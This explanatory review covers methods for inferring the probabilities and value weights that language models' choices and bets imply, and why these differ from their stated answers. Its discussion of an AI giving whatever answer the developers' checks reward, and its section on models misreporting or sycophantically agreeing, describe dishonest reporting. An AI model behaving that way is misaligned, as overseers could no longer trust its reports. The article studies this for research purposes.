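# Recovering the quantities an AI system's behaviour implies when its direct answers differ

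## What does it mean for an AI system to imply a quantity it does not state?

People ask language models for numbers, such as the chance of rain, the population of a town, or how much weight to give a job candidate's experience. A model's choices can also imply numbers. Suppose a model says an event has a 30% chance of happening, then turns down a bet that gains four points if the event happens and loses one point if it does not. At 30%, the bet is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, so anyone who believed 30% and cared only about average winnings would take it. The bet breaks even at 20%, so someone who cared only about average winnings would refuse it only if they put the chance below that.

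The answer of 30% is the model's *stated estimate*, the number it gives when asked for the quantity directly. "Below 20%" is a rough *implied estimate*, the number that best accounts for a model's choices, bets, comparisons or samples under a stated set of assumptions. The bet is an *indirect measure*, a task whose result depends on a quantity without asking for it. An implied estimate depends on the assumptions as much as on the choices. If the model cares about more than average points, its refusal also fits a belief of 30% combined with a strong dislike of losing, and a single refusal is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

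Real models show such mismatches. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine models 16 questions about patients who might have kidney disease, players in the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability outright. Others measured it indirectly, for example by asking whether the model would vote to eliminate a given player if this were the last round. When the wording presented the action as a bet, the weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act, although the payoffs were the same under the other wordings. This effect largely vanished in the strongest model.

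### Four kinds of quantity

What counts as a check on a number, stated or implied, depends on what the number is about.

| Kind of quantity | Example | Is there a true value to check against? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | The chance that a patient has kidney disease | Only in part: the outcome is a fact, the 30% is not |
| Magnitude in the world | A city's population, the date of a treaty, an unemployment rate | Yes |
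| Weight or exchange rate between goods | How many false alarms a model treats as equal to one missed case | No, not outside the model |
| Quantity about the model itself | How often it would answer a certain question correctly | Often: researchers can run the model and count |

Probabilities are hard to check against a single outcome. A patient either has the disease or does not, and neither result refutes an estimate of 30%. Many outcomes together can refute a model's estimates, because roughly 30% of the patients to whom it assigns 30% should turn out to be ill. Researchers can also score each estimate by its squared distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An estimate of 30% then scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. Researchers can rank sets of probabilities by their average score over many events, where lower is better.

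No census or instrument could show whether the weights and exchange rates implied by a model's behaviour are correct. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes *credence*, which is degree of belief and runs from 0 to 1, from *utility*, the numerical counterpart of desire. Utility has no obvious absolute scale and is arguably only relative. An exchange rate is still meaningful without an absolute scale because it is a ratio. If one unit of good A adds 6 to a model's utility and one unit of good B adds 2, one unit of A is worth three units of B, and doubling every utility doesn't change that. Researchers can check such a rate only against the model's other choices, or against a rate they have trained into the model themselves.

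Comparing a model's figure with the real population of a city tests whether the figure is accurate, but an accurate figure need not be an honest report. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI weather reporter whose developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine, so they can reward correct answers only about the first three. One system might learn to report its best guess on every question, while another might learn to give whatever answer the developers' checking procedure would mark as correct. The two would look the same during training, but their answers about sunshine could differ. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. A good record on populations and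 dates is therefore some reassurance about a model's other stated estimates, but it cannot guarantee that they are honest.

### How a model produces a number

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of computation that mix in information from earlier tokens, and produces a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

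An answer of "30%" is itself a few sampled tokens, so a second run may well produce "25%". The probability that a model writes "yes" next need not equal the probability it would assign to the event in question.

Work on implied estimates often uses log-odds and temperature. The *log-odds* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%. The same change in percentage points moves the log-odds more near the extremes. Going from 50% to 51% raises it by 0.04, while going from 1% to 2% raises it by 0.70, which is fitting because the event has become twice as likely. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly tokens are drawn, by dividing the log-odds between any two tokens by a chosen number. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%, "yes" comes up 80% of the time at temperature 1, about 94% at 0.5, about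 67% at 2, and every time near zero. Smolin and Wilder collected all their answers at temperature 1, so the spread they saw reflected the model's own probabilities.

The *context window* is the text available to a model when it predicts the next token: the instructions, the conversation so far and any reasoning it has already written. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. (Some chat products now store notes between conversations, but a researcher can leave that feature off.) A researcher can therefore ask a model the same question in two hundred separate context windows without earlier answers affecting later ones, whereas a person asked two hundred times would remember the last answer, get bored and try to look consistent. If the model picks option A in 140 of them, the researcher has a choice rate of 70%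 with a standard error of about three percentage points, and can then change one word and repeat the experiment.

A model's repeated answers to a question do not all come from one settled opinion. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out their reasoning about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences in the written reasoning. An estimate pooled over many conversations is therefore an average, and the answers in a particular conversation may differ greatly from it. Chalmers draws a stronger conclusion in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that a user is best understood as talking to a virtual entity tied to one conversation, not to the abstract model. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar idea in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, that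 a chess session and a poetry session are in effect two agents with different goals.

### Two readings of "implicit"

Whether a model can have beliefs is disputed, and the dispute tends to interrupt attempts at measurement. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, retells an exchange in which a speaker mentions a model's reported beliefs and someone in the audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker replies that it is not clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. The reply is fair, but it leaves open what an implied estimate would be an estimate of. Philosophers offer two main answers.

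On the *interpretationist* reading, a belief is whatever best predicts a system's behaviour, regardless of the system's internal structure. Smolin and Wilder take their version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, add that Goldstein and Lederman choose between rival attributions by a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces the view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and quotes Davidson's remark that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs "is all there is to learn".

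On this view, we infer beliefs and desires together from behaviour, which is why the refused bet was ambiguous. Observing more behaviour can help separate them. For example, we could offer the same model a bet on a fair coin that gains two points or loses one, which is also worth half a point on average. A model that dislikes losing should tend to refuse this bet too. If it accepts, that is evidence that it refused the first bet because it thought the original event was unlikely. Smolin and Wilder do something like this on a large scale. They treat the belief as a *latent variable*, an unobserved number that several answers are assumed to depend on. They infer it from those answers and test whether it predicts others they have held back. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-back answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

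Someone who rejects interpretationism can still use results like these. Berger and Dung borrow Chalmers's term *quasi-belief* for a state that meets the interpretationist definition, whether or not it is really a belief.

The *representational* reading requires more. Herrmann and Levinstein look for something inside the model that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They set four standards. Accuracy requires the internal marks to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence requires them to fit together, so if "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets 0.9, then "the dog is to the left of the cup" should also get about 0.9, and the denial of either about 0.1. Uniformity requires the same encoding across subjects, so a method that works for the locations of cities also works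 for the sizes of numbers. Use requires the encoding to shape the output. If researchers push the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model that had been recommending an umbrella should start to give worse advice. A model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very useful to speak of beliefs in a model with no internal representation that met them to any degree.

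They looked inside models partly because behaviour offered so little evidence. A model cannot collect its winnings, and it is unclear that it would care about them if it could. In 2024 they could also say that models did no long-term planning, but that claim is now out of date. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a task into steps, write and test software across many files, and revise their plans when something fails. The point about winnings still stands, since a model cannot exchange points awarded in a prompt for anything.

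An interpretationist and a representationalist can disagree about the same model. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a model could have internal states that represent the world while its behaviour was too disorganised for an interpretationist to credit it with beliefs. They add that this would trouble a representationalist too if the disorder meant that the internal states were not steadily guiding the output. The opposite case is at least as likely. A model's bets, votes and forecasts could all fit a single number even though the model arrives at them by different internal routes for different subjects. An interpretationist would credit this model with a belief, but by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards it fails on uniformity and has no single belief-like representation. They cite some weak evidence that real models are like this, from experiments in which the internal direction that separated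 true from false statements about cities changed when the statements contained a negation. Smolin and Wilder report that their strongest models do well on the behavioural test, but they leave open whether a belief also needs a particular kind of internal state.

The readings can also yield different numbers. Suppose the model that answered 30% and refused the bet goes on to make hundreds of varied choices, just as a simple points-maximiser with a belief of 15% would. Researchers also find an internal encoding at 30% that meets the four standards reasonably well. The interpretationist reading gives 15%, unless another pairing of belief and desire predicts the choices better, while the representational reading gives 30%. The two numbers can differ only so far, because an encoding that had no bearing on the model's choices would fail the standard of use.

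Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this dependence on behaviour further. They find no consensus on whether current models have beliefs, and they doubt that internal evidence alone could settle the question. Their example is *acceptance*, which in philosophy means treating a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. An engineer may accept for a calculation that a beam will hold, but stop accepting it when lives depend on the answer. A model could encode an accepted claim consistently across many subjects, and the claim could guide what the model writes, so it might pass the same tests as a belief. The difference is that a belief should change with the evidence but not when only the stakes rise, and testing this requires observing what the model does in many different settings.

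## Why would a model's direct answer differ from what its behaviour implies?

Suppose a model's direct answer is that privacy and security matter equally, but it picks the more secure option in nine dilemmas out of ten. This mismatch has at least six possible explanations, each of which predicts a different pattern in the data.

| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| The two questions measure different things | The gap shrinks as researchers make the questions match |
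| The answer format distorts the number | Stated answers pile up on a few values and move when the scale changes, while choices stay put |
| Training favours a neutral or cautious answer | Stated answers cluster on "equal" or "it depends", while choices lean one way |
| The model lacks access to what drives its choices | Its account of itself is no better than an outsider's guess, whatever it stands to gain |
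| The model misreports | The stated answer changes with the audience or the reward, while choices and internal evidence do not |
| The model does not act on what it has | The stated answer is right and the choice is wrong |

Mismatched questions and distorting formats are faults in the experiment. Researchers should rule them out before they conclude anything about the model.

### Questions that do not match

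*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices in concrete scenarios. One of the 23 general questions was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and GPT-4.1 said yes. In a scenario where it controlled a car about to hit five pedestrians, it chose to swerve if that meant hitting one other person, but not if it meant hitting two.

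In one study, researchers asked models each general question in ten paraphrases. They measured how often a model endorsed the principle and how often it followed that principle across a set of scenarios. The score was the absolute difference between the two rates, so a model that endorsed a principle in nine of ten paraphrases and followed it in half the scenarios would score 0.4. The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 scored 1.0, which means its choices in the scenarios always contradicted its direct answers.

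These averages overstate the inconsistency. An absolute difference cannot be negative, so noise raises the average. If a model were evenly split on both kinds of question and each rate were estimated from ten answers, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.18. The paired questions also differ in content, so a perfectly consistent model could answer them differently. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five might not sacrifice two. Another general question asks whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, while its scenario tells the model that it is Peter and asks whom it likes. A third asks whether language models *should* avoid gender stereotypes, while its scenario asks for the pronoun that follows "The nurse walked into the room".

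Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It was larger for GPT-4.1 (0.697) than for Gemini (0.424), and they infer that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. But the comparison gives little evidence about what happens inside either model, because they calculated the divergence from the answers alone and it is very sensitive to rates near 0 or 1. For example, a drop of 40 percentage points gives 0.51 if it is from 90% to 50%, but 0.34 if it is from 70% to 30%.

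The same problem affects studies of people. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants said which qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated actual responses. Their stated priorities were almost unrelated to their ratings when the researchers measured the qualities by features of the text, but positively related when the researchers used other participants' impressions of those qualities.

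A model's choice in an imagined dilemma may also be closer to a statement than to behaviour, because it has no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises this objection to most studies of what models prefer, and requires the 20 models it tests to carry out the tasks they choose.

### Rounding, favourite values and words

Models asked for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 leave most of the scale unused. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Each model used 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and the three it used most made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions and got 79% of those right. Rounding to the nearest five changes a rating by at most 2.5 points. Habitually answering 100 loses more information, because it gives the same rating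 to questions on which the model's choices might imply 70% confidence and questions on which they might imply 99%.

The choice of scale affected how well confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang measured this with an efficiency score that equals 1 when the separation is as good as the model's accuracy would allow. Moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. When they allowed only numbers from 60 to 100, the ratings stayed bunched near the top.

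When a model answers in words such as "unlikely", the reader has to convert them into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign numbers to eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51, compared with about 37 in earlier studies of people. A reader who gives a model's "unlikely" its usual human meaning will therefore tend to infer a lower probability than the model's own number for the word.

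Their roundtrip test measures how much a number changes when a model translates it into words and back. They gave a model a number, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and in a separate query asked what number that phrase represents. If a model turns 43 into "fairly unlikely" and then turns "fairly unlikely" into 35, the error is 8 points. They ran 150 trials per model, using 30 randomly drawn numbers five times each.

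For comparison, a model that ignored the input and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. A model that only ever gives *k* different numbers has an average error of at least 25/*k*. It does best by dividing the scale into *k* equal bands and answering with the middle of the right one. Each band is 100/*k* wide, and the average distance from its middle is a quarter of that.

| Model | Distinct numbers used | Lowest possible error | Actual error | Excess |
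|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 | 25.6 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than they would have by always answering 50. Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's inputs and outputs to estimate chance performance, and could not distinguish Mistral 7B's result from chance.

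Because the test involves no event for the model to have a belief about, the errors come from translation alone. For GPT-5.5, translation might explain a typical gap of four or five points between a verbal answer and an implied estimate, but not a gap of thirty points. For Llama 3 8B, it could explain almost any gap.

A model sometimes gives an implausible answer because it misreads the question. The small model gpt-oss-20b once answered 1% when asked to explain its number for "almost certain", because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

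### The text around the question

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held a model's answers fixed and changed only how they measured confidence in them. They asked five open models, of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a best guess on each question and the probability that the guess was correct. They compared this stated confidence with a *token score*, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the same guess. The token score depends on the text before the guess, averaging 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

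The change also affected which measure looked better. A standard test is the AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, while the token score had 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Two researchers with identical answers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether models express their confidence better in words, depending on which prompt they used for the token score.

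Across 20 combinations of four question sets and five models, changing the prompt moved the difference between the two measures by 0.189 on average. With the bare question, that difference had averaged only 0.145. On expected calibration error, which is the average distance between confidence and the actual rate of right answers, changing the prompt moved the difference by 0.287, compared with an initial 0.304. On each test, which measure was better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

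Most of the shift came from the instructions. When Kim and Kang moved from a prompt that asked only for a short answer to the original prompt, the difference changed by 0.050 on AUROC and 0.113 on calibration error, with no clear switches. A likely reason is that a model given a bare question normally begins with a full sentence, so a two-word answer is improbable however confident the model is in its content.

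The models also stated 0.114 more confidence in a right answer when it appeared in the dataset's standard form than when it appeared under another accepted name. They were only about half as much, 0.056, more confident in the standard right answer than in another model's plausible wrong one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

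### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several guesses from one person can improve accuracy, and the same might work for a model. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for a single number with asking for five estimates and a weight for each. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% directly. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

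Asking for several answers instead of one made less difference than advocates might hope. Jhang preregistered 45 tests, some of biases in single answers and some of the effect of asking for several, and 11 held up. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had set in advance, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had occurred and then asked for its probability, requesting five estimates moved the answer about 10.7 points further from 100%. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved by about 4 points.

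A follow-up tested four other models on problems whose correct answers can be worked out from the facts given. Some required updating a probability. For example, if 1% of parts are faulty and a test flags 90% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones, a flagged part has an 8.3% chance of being faulty. Other problems gave the same facts as either success rates or failure rates.

| Request | Average error, updating problems (points) | Average error, success/failure problems (points) |
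|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic steps, then a number | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for weights raised the error on updating problems by 2.75 points. Whether Jhang then used the weights or took a plain average of the same estimates made a difference of only about 0.05 points, so the request itself had changed the numbers the models produced. On the success/failure problems, the advantage of weighted estimates over a single number came largely from one model, Gemma 4 26B.

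Writing out the arithmetic removed most of the error, so much of the error in the single-number answers came from skipping the working. A model's bets and stated probabilities may therefore differ only because it can reason before it bets but must state a probability immediately.

Jhang's results also suggest that the advice to use a smaller scale does not always apply. Scales of 0–13 and 0–15 increased the error by 7 to 12 points compared with 0–100. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas Jhang measured how far answers were from a known probability. A smaller scale may help with the first task but hurt with the second, where the model must also convert the probability to the scale, for example 8.3% to 1.08 out of 13.

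### Neutral answers

A model that must choose between two values may express a preference it barely has. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this matters with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They measured stated preferences by asking the models which of two values should take priority, and revealed preferences by giving them 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served certain values. They ranked the 16 values both ways and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

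When models had to pick an option in both the questions about stated values and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about stated values, the correlation rose markedly across models, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could give those answers in the dilemmas too, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

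The reason is that Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, which removed weak preferences and kept the strong ones. In the stated part, between 48.2% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral. When many models also gave neutral answers in the dilemmas, too few decisive choices remained for a reliable ranking. The near-zero correlations are therefore poor evidence that values and behaviour conflict. The 0.7 figure is also limited, because it reflects only the stated comparisons on which the model took a side.

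Training could lead a model to give neutral answers when asked directly. Gu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to 84% of their general questions, even when told to pick one of two options, but took sides in concrete scenarios. They attribute this to a shallow form of training that leads the model to avoid commitment. But "it depends" may be an accurate answer. If it is, the model's choices should vary with the details of each dilemma, whereas a model that was only trained to sound neutral could still favour the same side every time.

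Comparing models before and after this training often fails to show its effect. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), models without the later training picked the first listed option on at least 94.9% of questions, so their answers revealed no preferences to compare. *Whose Norms?* (2026) was able to compare models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Training moved Llama and, more mildly, Qwen towards allowing personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norms, so it does not seem to make models uniformly more cautious. Neutral wording also may not produce neutral behaviour. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), telling GPT and Gemini models to be neutral and unbiased did little to reduce their preference for themselves.

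### Missing access and misreporting

In one of Gu and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-4.1 plays Peter and prefers a very attractive partner to one who earns more. When it plays Kate, who has the same looks and income as Peter and faces the same kind of choice, it prefers the higher earner. Asked to justify Kate's choice, it cites compatibility and stability but does not mention gender, which is what changed between the two cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of experiments in which people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

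The model may have no access to what drove its choice. If so, its reports about itself should be no more accurate than an outsider's. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one such result, in which models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A model can also have only partial access to its own internal states. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activations and asked it whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every trial, but its confidence was lower on altered trials, and this difference distinguished them from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence that models trained to take risks described themselves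 as risk-seeking, though such a model might only be repeating a fact about itself that it picked up in training.

A model would be misreporting if it used one number in its choices but gave a different one when asked. The closest evidence is about agreement with users. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested a model before and after instruction training, using multiple-choice questions where the prompt asserted a wrong answer. Training hardly changed the components that retrieve the answer, but it more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest components that carry the asserted opinion, from 0.051 to 0.116. A model can therefore retrieve one answer and be pulled towards another. This does not show an intention to deceive, and the mechanism existed before the training.

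The story about Kate fits either explanation. Researchers could separate them by varying who asks and which answers earn approval. If the model only lacks access to the quantities its behaviour implies, its account should not change systematically with these variations.

### When the behaviour is at fault

Sometimes a model's direct answer is a better guide to its beliefs than its behaviour is. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three of the failures described, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to move that way. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its moves would conclude that it had not noticed the wall.

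Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move, using the model's activations to infer its position and its past choices to infer its preferences. The average loss was 0.467 when they forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The 0.268 probably includes some measurement error, because the inferred preferences predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from.

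### Which gaps remain after better measurement

Careful design removes much of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder wrote three matched instructions that should lead to the same action: act if the probability exceeds one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at two to one. For the most capable models, a relationship fitted to two of these wordings explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in responses to the third. These models' stated probabilities were also fairly good measures of the belief inferred from all their answers. A better protocol should also shrink many of the gaps that come from rounding, translating words, forced choices between nearly equal options and missing working, at least in strong models.

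In weaker models, part of the gap remains even when the questions are matched. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model's answers can reflect one underlying number, but that each wording puts it on a different scale. The model's stated 60% and the 40% implied by its bets might then rise and fall together without being equal.

Better measurement does not explain why GPT-4.1 reversed its choice when Peter was changed to Kate, or why its justification did not mention gender. It also does not show whether Claude's neutral answers were accurate. Reminding models of their stated values does not reliably make their choices match those values. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. A few models became more consistent, many became less consistent, and the Claude models consistently got worse.

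## How can a probability be recovered from decisions and bets?

The oldest method is to offer bets at different odds. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, treated a degree of belief as a disposition to act, which an observer can measure by the bets a person will accept. Someone who will risk one pound to win four if it rains, but not to win three, acts as if the chance of rain is between 20% and 25%.

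Suppose a bet gains *r* points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not. If the event has probability *p*, the average result is *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*), or *p*(*r* + 1) − 1, which is above zero when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). The value 1/(*r* + 1) is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which a model takes the action that gains points if the event occurs. The threshold is 33.3% for a gain of two points, 20% for four, 10% for nine and 5% for nineteen.

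The model in the opening example stated 30% and refused a gain of four. Suppose it accepts a gain of nine. If it chooses only to maximise its average points, the refusal implies a probability below 20% and the acceptance implies one above 10%, so the stated 30% is outside that range.

Further bets narrow the range. A bet with a gain of six has a threshold of about 14%, so the model's answer to it would cut the range roughly in half. Raising the payoff in steps until the choice changes is called *titration*. Near the payoff where the choice changes, a model may accept in one conversation and refuse in the next, so researchers repeat each offer and look for the *indifference point*, the payoff at which the model accepts half the time.

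Offering a model fixed bets, which it only has to accept or refuse, avoids relying on how it interprets the word "odds". Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models what fair odds they would offer on their own answers to questions about causes. GPT-4o offered 1:1 on 55% of its answers. GPT-4 Turbo offered 1:1 on 22% and lower odds on the rest. Those odds would imply that each answer had at most a 50% chance of being right, but 71% of them were right. Mistral nearly always offered odds above 1:1. Pawitan and Holmes concluded that the models interpreted "odds" differently.

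### Titration with a known answer

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran titrations on problems whose correct probabilities they knew. Each problem gave a table of past cases, with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case. In separate conversations, the model stated a probability and decided whether to label the case positive under nine sets of penalties for wrong answers. If the penalty is 2 for a wrong "positive" and 8 for a wrong "negative", answering "positive" gives the lower average penalty when the probability that the case is positive exceeds 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. The nine sets put this threshold at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.

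A consistent model should answer "positive" at every threshold below its probability and "negative" at every threshold above it. If its answer changes from "positive" to "negative" between the 30% and 40% thresholds, its implied probability lies in that range. If its answer switches back and forth as the threshold rises, no single probability accounts for its choices.

| Model | Single switch, no features | Single switch, five features |
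|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71.4% | 44.5% |

When a model's choices switched only once, its implied and stated estimates were close for the models in the top three rows and further apart for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. This comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it leaves out the cases where their choices made the least sense.

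Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked it only to choose an action. It reliably picked the action with the lower expected loss when it used reasoning, but did so between 87.0% and 89.9% of the time without reasoning. More than one in ten of those choices without reasoning were wrong, even though the model didn't have to estimate the probability. An observer who assumed the model decided soundly would have mistaken these errors for odd beliefs about the probability.

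### Belief or preference?

Even perfectly consistent choices don't determine a probability by themselves, because they also depend on how the model weights losses against gains. Suppose the model in the opening example gives each lost point λ times the weight of a point gained. It then accepts a bet when *p* × *r* is greater than λ(1 − *p*). At a probability of 30%, it refuses a bet that gains four points if 1.2 is less than 0.7λ, and accepts one that gains nine if 2.7 is greater than 0.7λ. Both conditions hold for any λ between about 1.7 and 3.9, so the stated 30% fits the choices if the model weights losses two or three times as heavily as gains.

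The model switches when *r* equals λ divided by the odds of the event, *p*/(1 − *p*), so the switch point determines only that ratio. If the model switches at exactly six points, it might assign the event a probability of 14% and weigh gains and losses equally, or assign it 30% and weigh losses about 2.6 times as heavily as gains. More bets of the same kind on the same event can't distinguish between these two explanations.

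Other bets can separate them. One is a bet on a fair coin. Another reverses the original bet, so the model gains *r* if the event does *not* happen and loses one point if it does.

| Account of the model | Accepts original bet above | Accepts fair-coin bet above | Accepts reversed bet above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 14%, λ = 1 | 6 points | 1 point | 0.17 points |
| Believes 30%, λ = 2.6 | 6 points | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |

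Both tests depend on λ staying the same from one bet to the next. A third test doesn't use λ. The model chooses between winning ten points if the patient has kidney disease and winning ten points if a wheel with a known chance of winning lands on a win. The options have the same best and worst results, so a model that prefers ten points to none should choose whichever it thinks is more likely to win. As the wheel's chance of winning changes, the point at which the model switches options gives its implied probability of kidney disease.

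This still assumes that the model's choices do not reflect an aversion to profiting from illness. Ramsey dealt with this difficulty by building his scale of value from *ethically neutral* propositions, whose truth matters to the person only because it decides the prize. If someone prefers prize A to prize B, but does not care whether A comes with heads and B with tails or the other way round, their degree of belief in heads is one half. The observer can then use that proposition to measure how much the person values other prizes, and use those values to measure other beliefs.

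Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, worked in the opposite direction. They took each model's stated probability of a disease as its belief, then found the costs of errors that best explained its diagnoses. In the opening example, this means accepting 30% and concluding that λ is between 1.7 and 3.9. The method recovers only ratios, such as the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm, because multiplying every cost and the assumed randomness by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. It also cannot show that the stated probability was wrong, because it uses that probability as an input.

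Sometimes a model's choices hardly respond to payoffs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering under high penalties for wrong answers when they could have declined, although their stated confidence carried useful information about which answers were right. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses nineteen and declining scores zero, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above 95%. Taken as bets, answers given under such penalties would therefore imply near certainty on every question. A strong habit of answering is a more likely explanation, and in that case the choices reveal little about belief.

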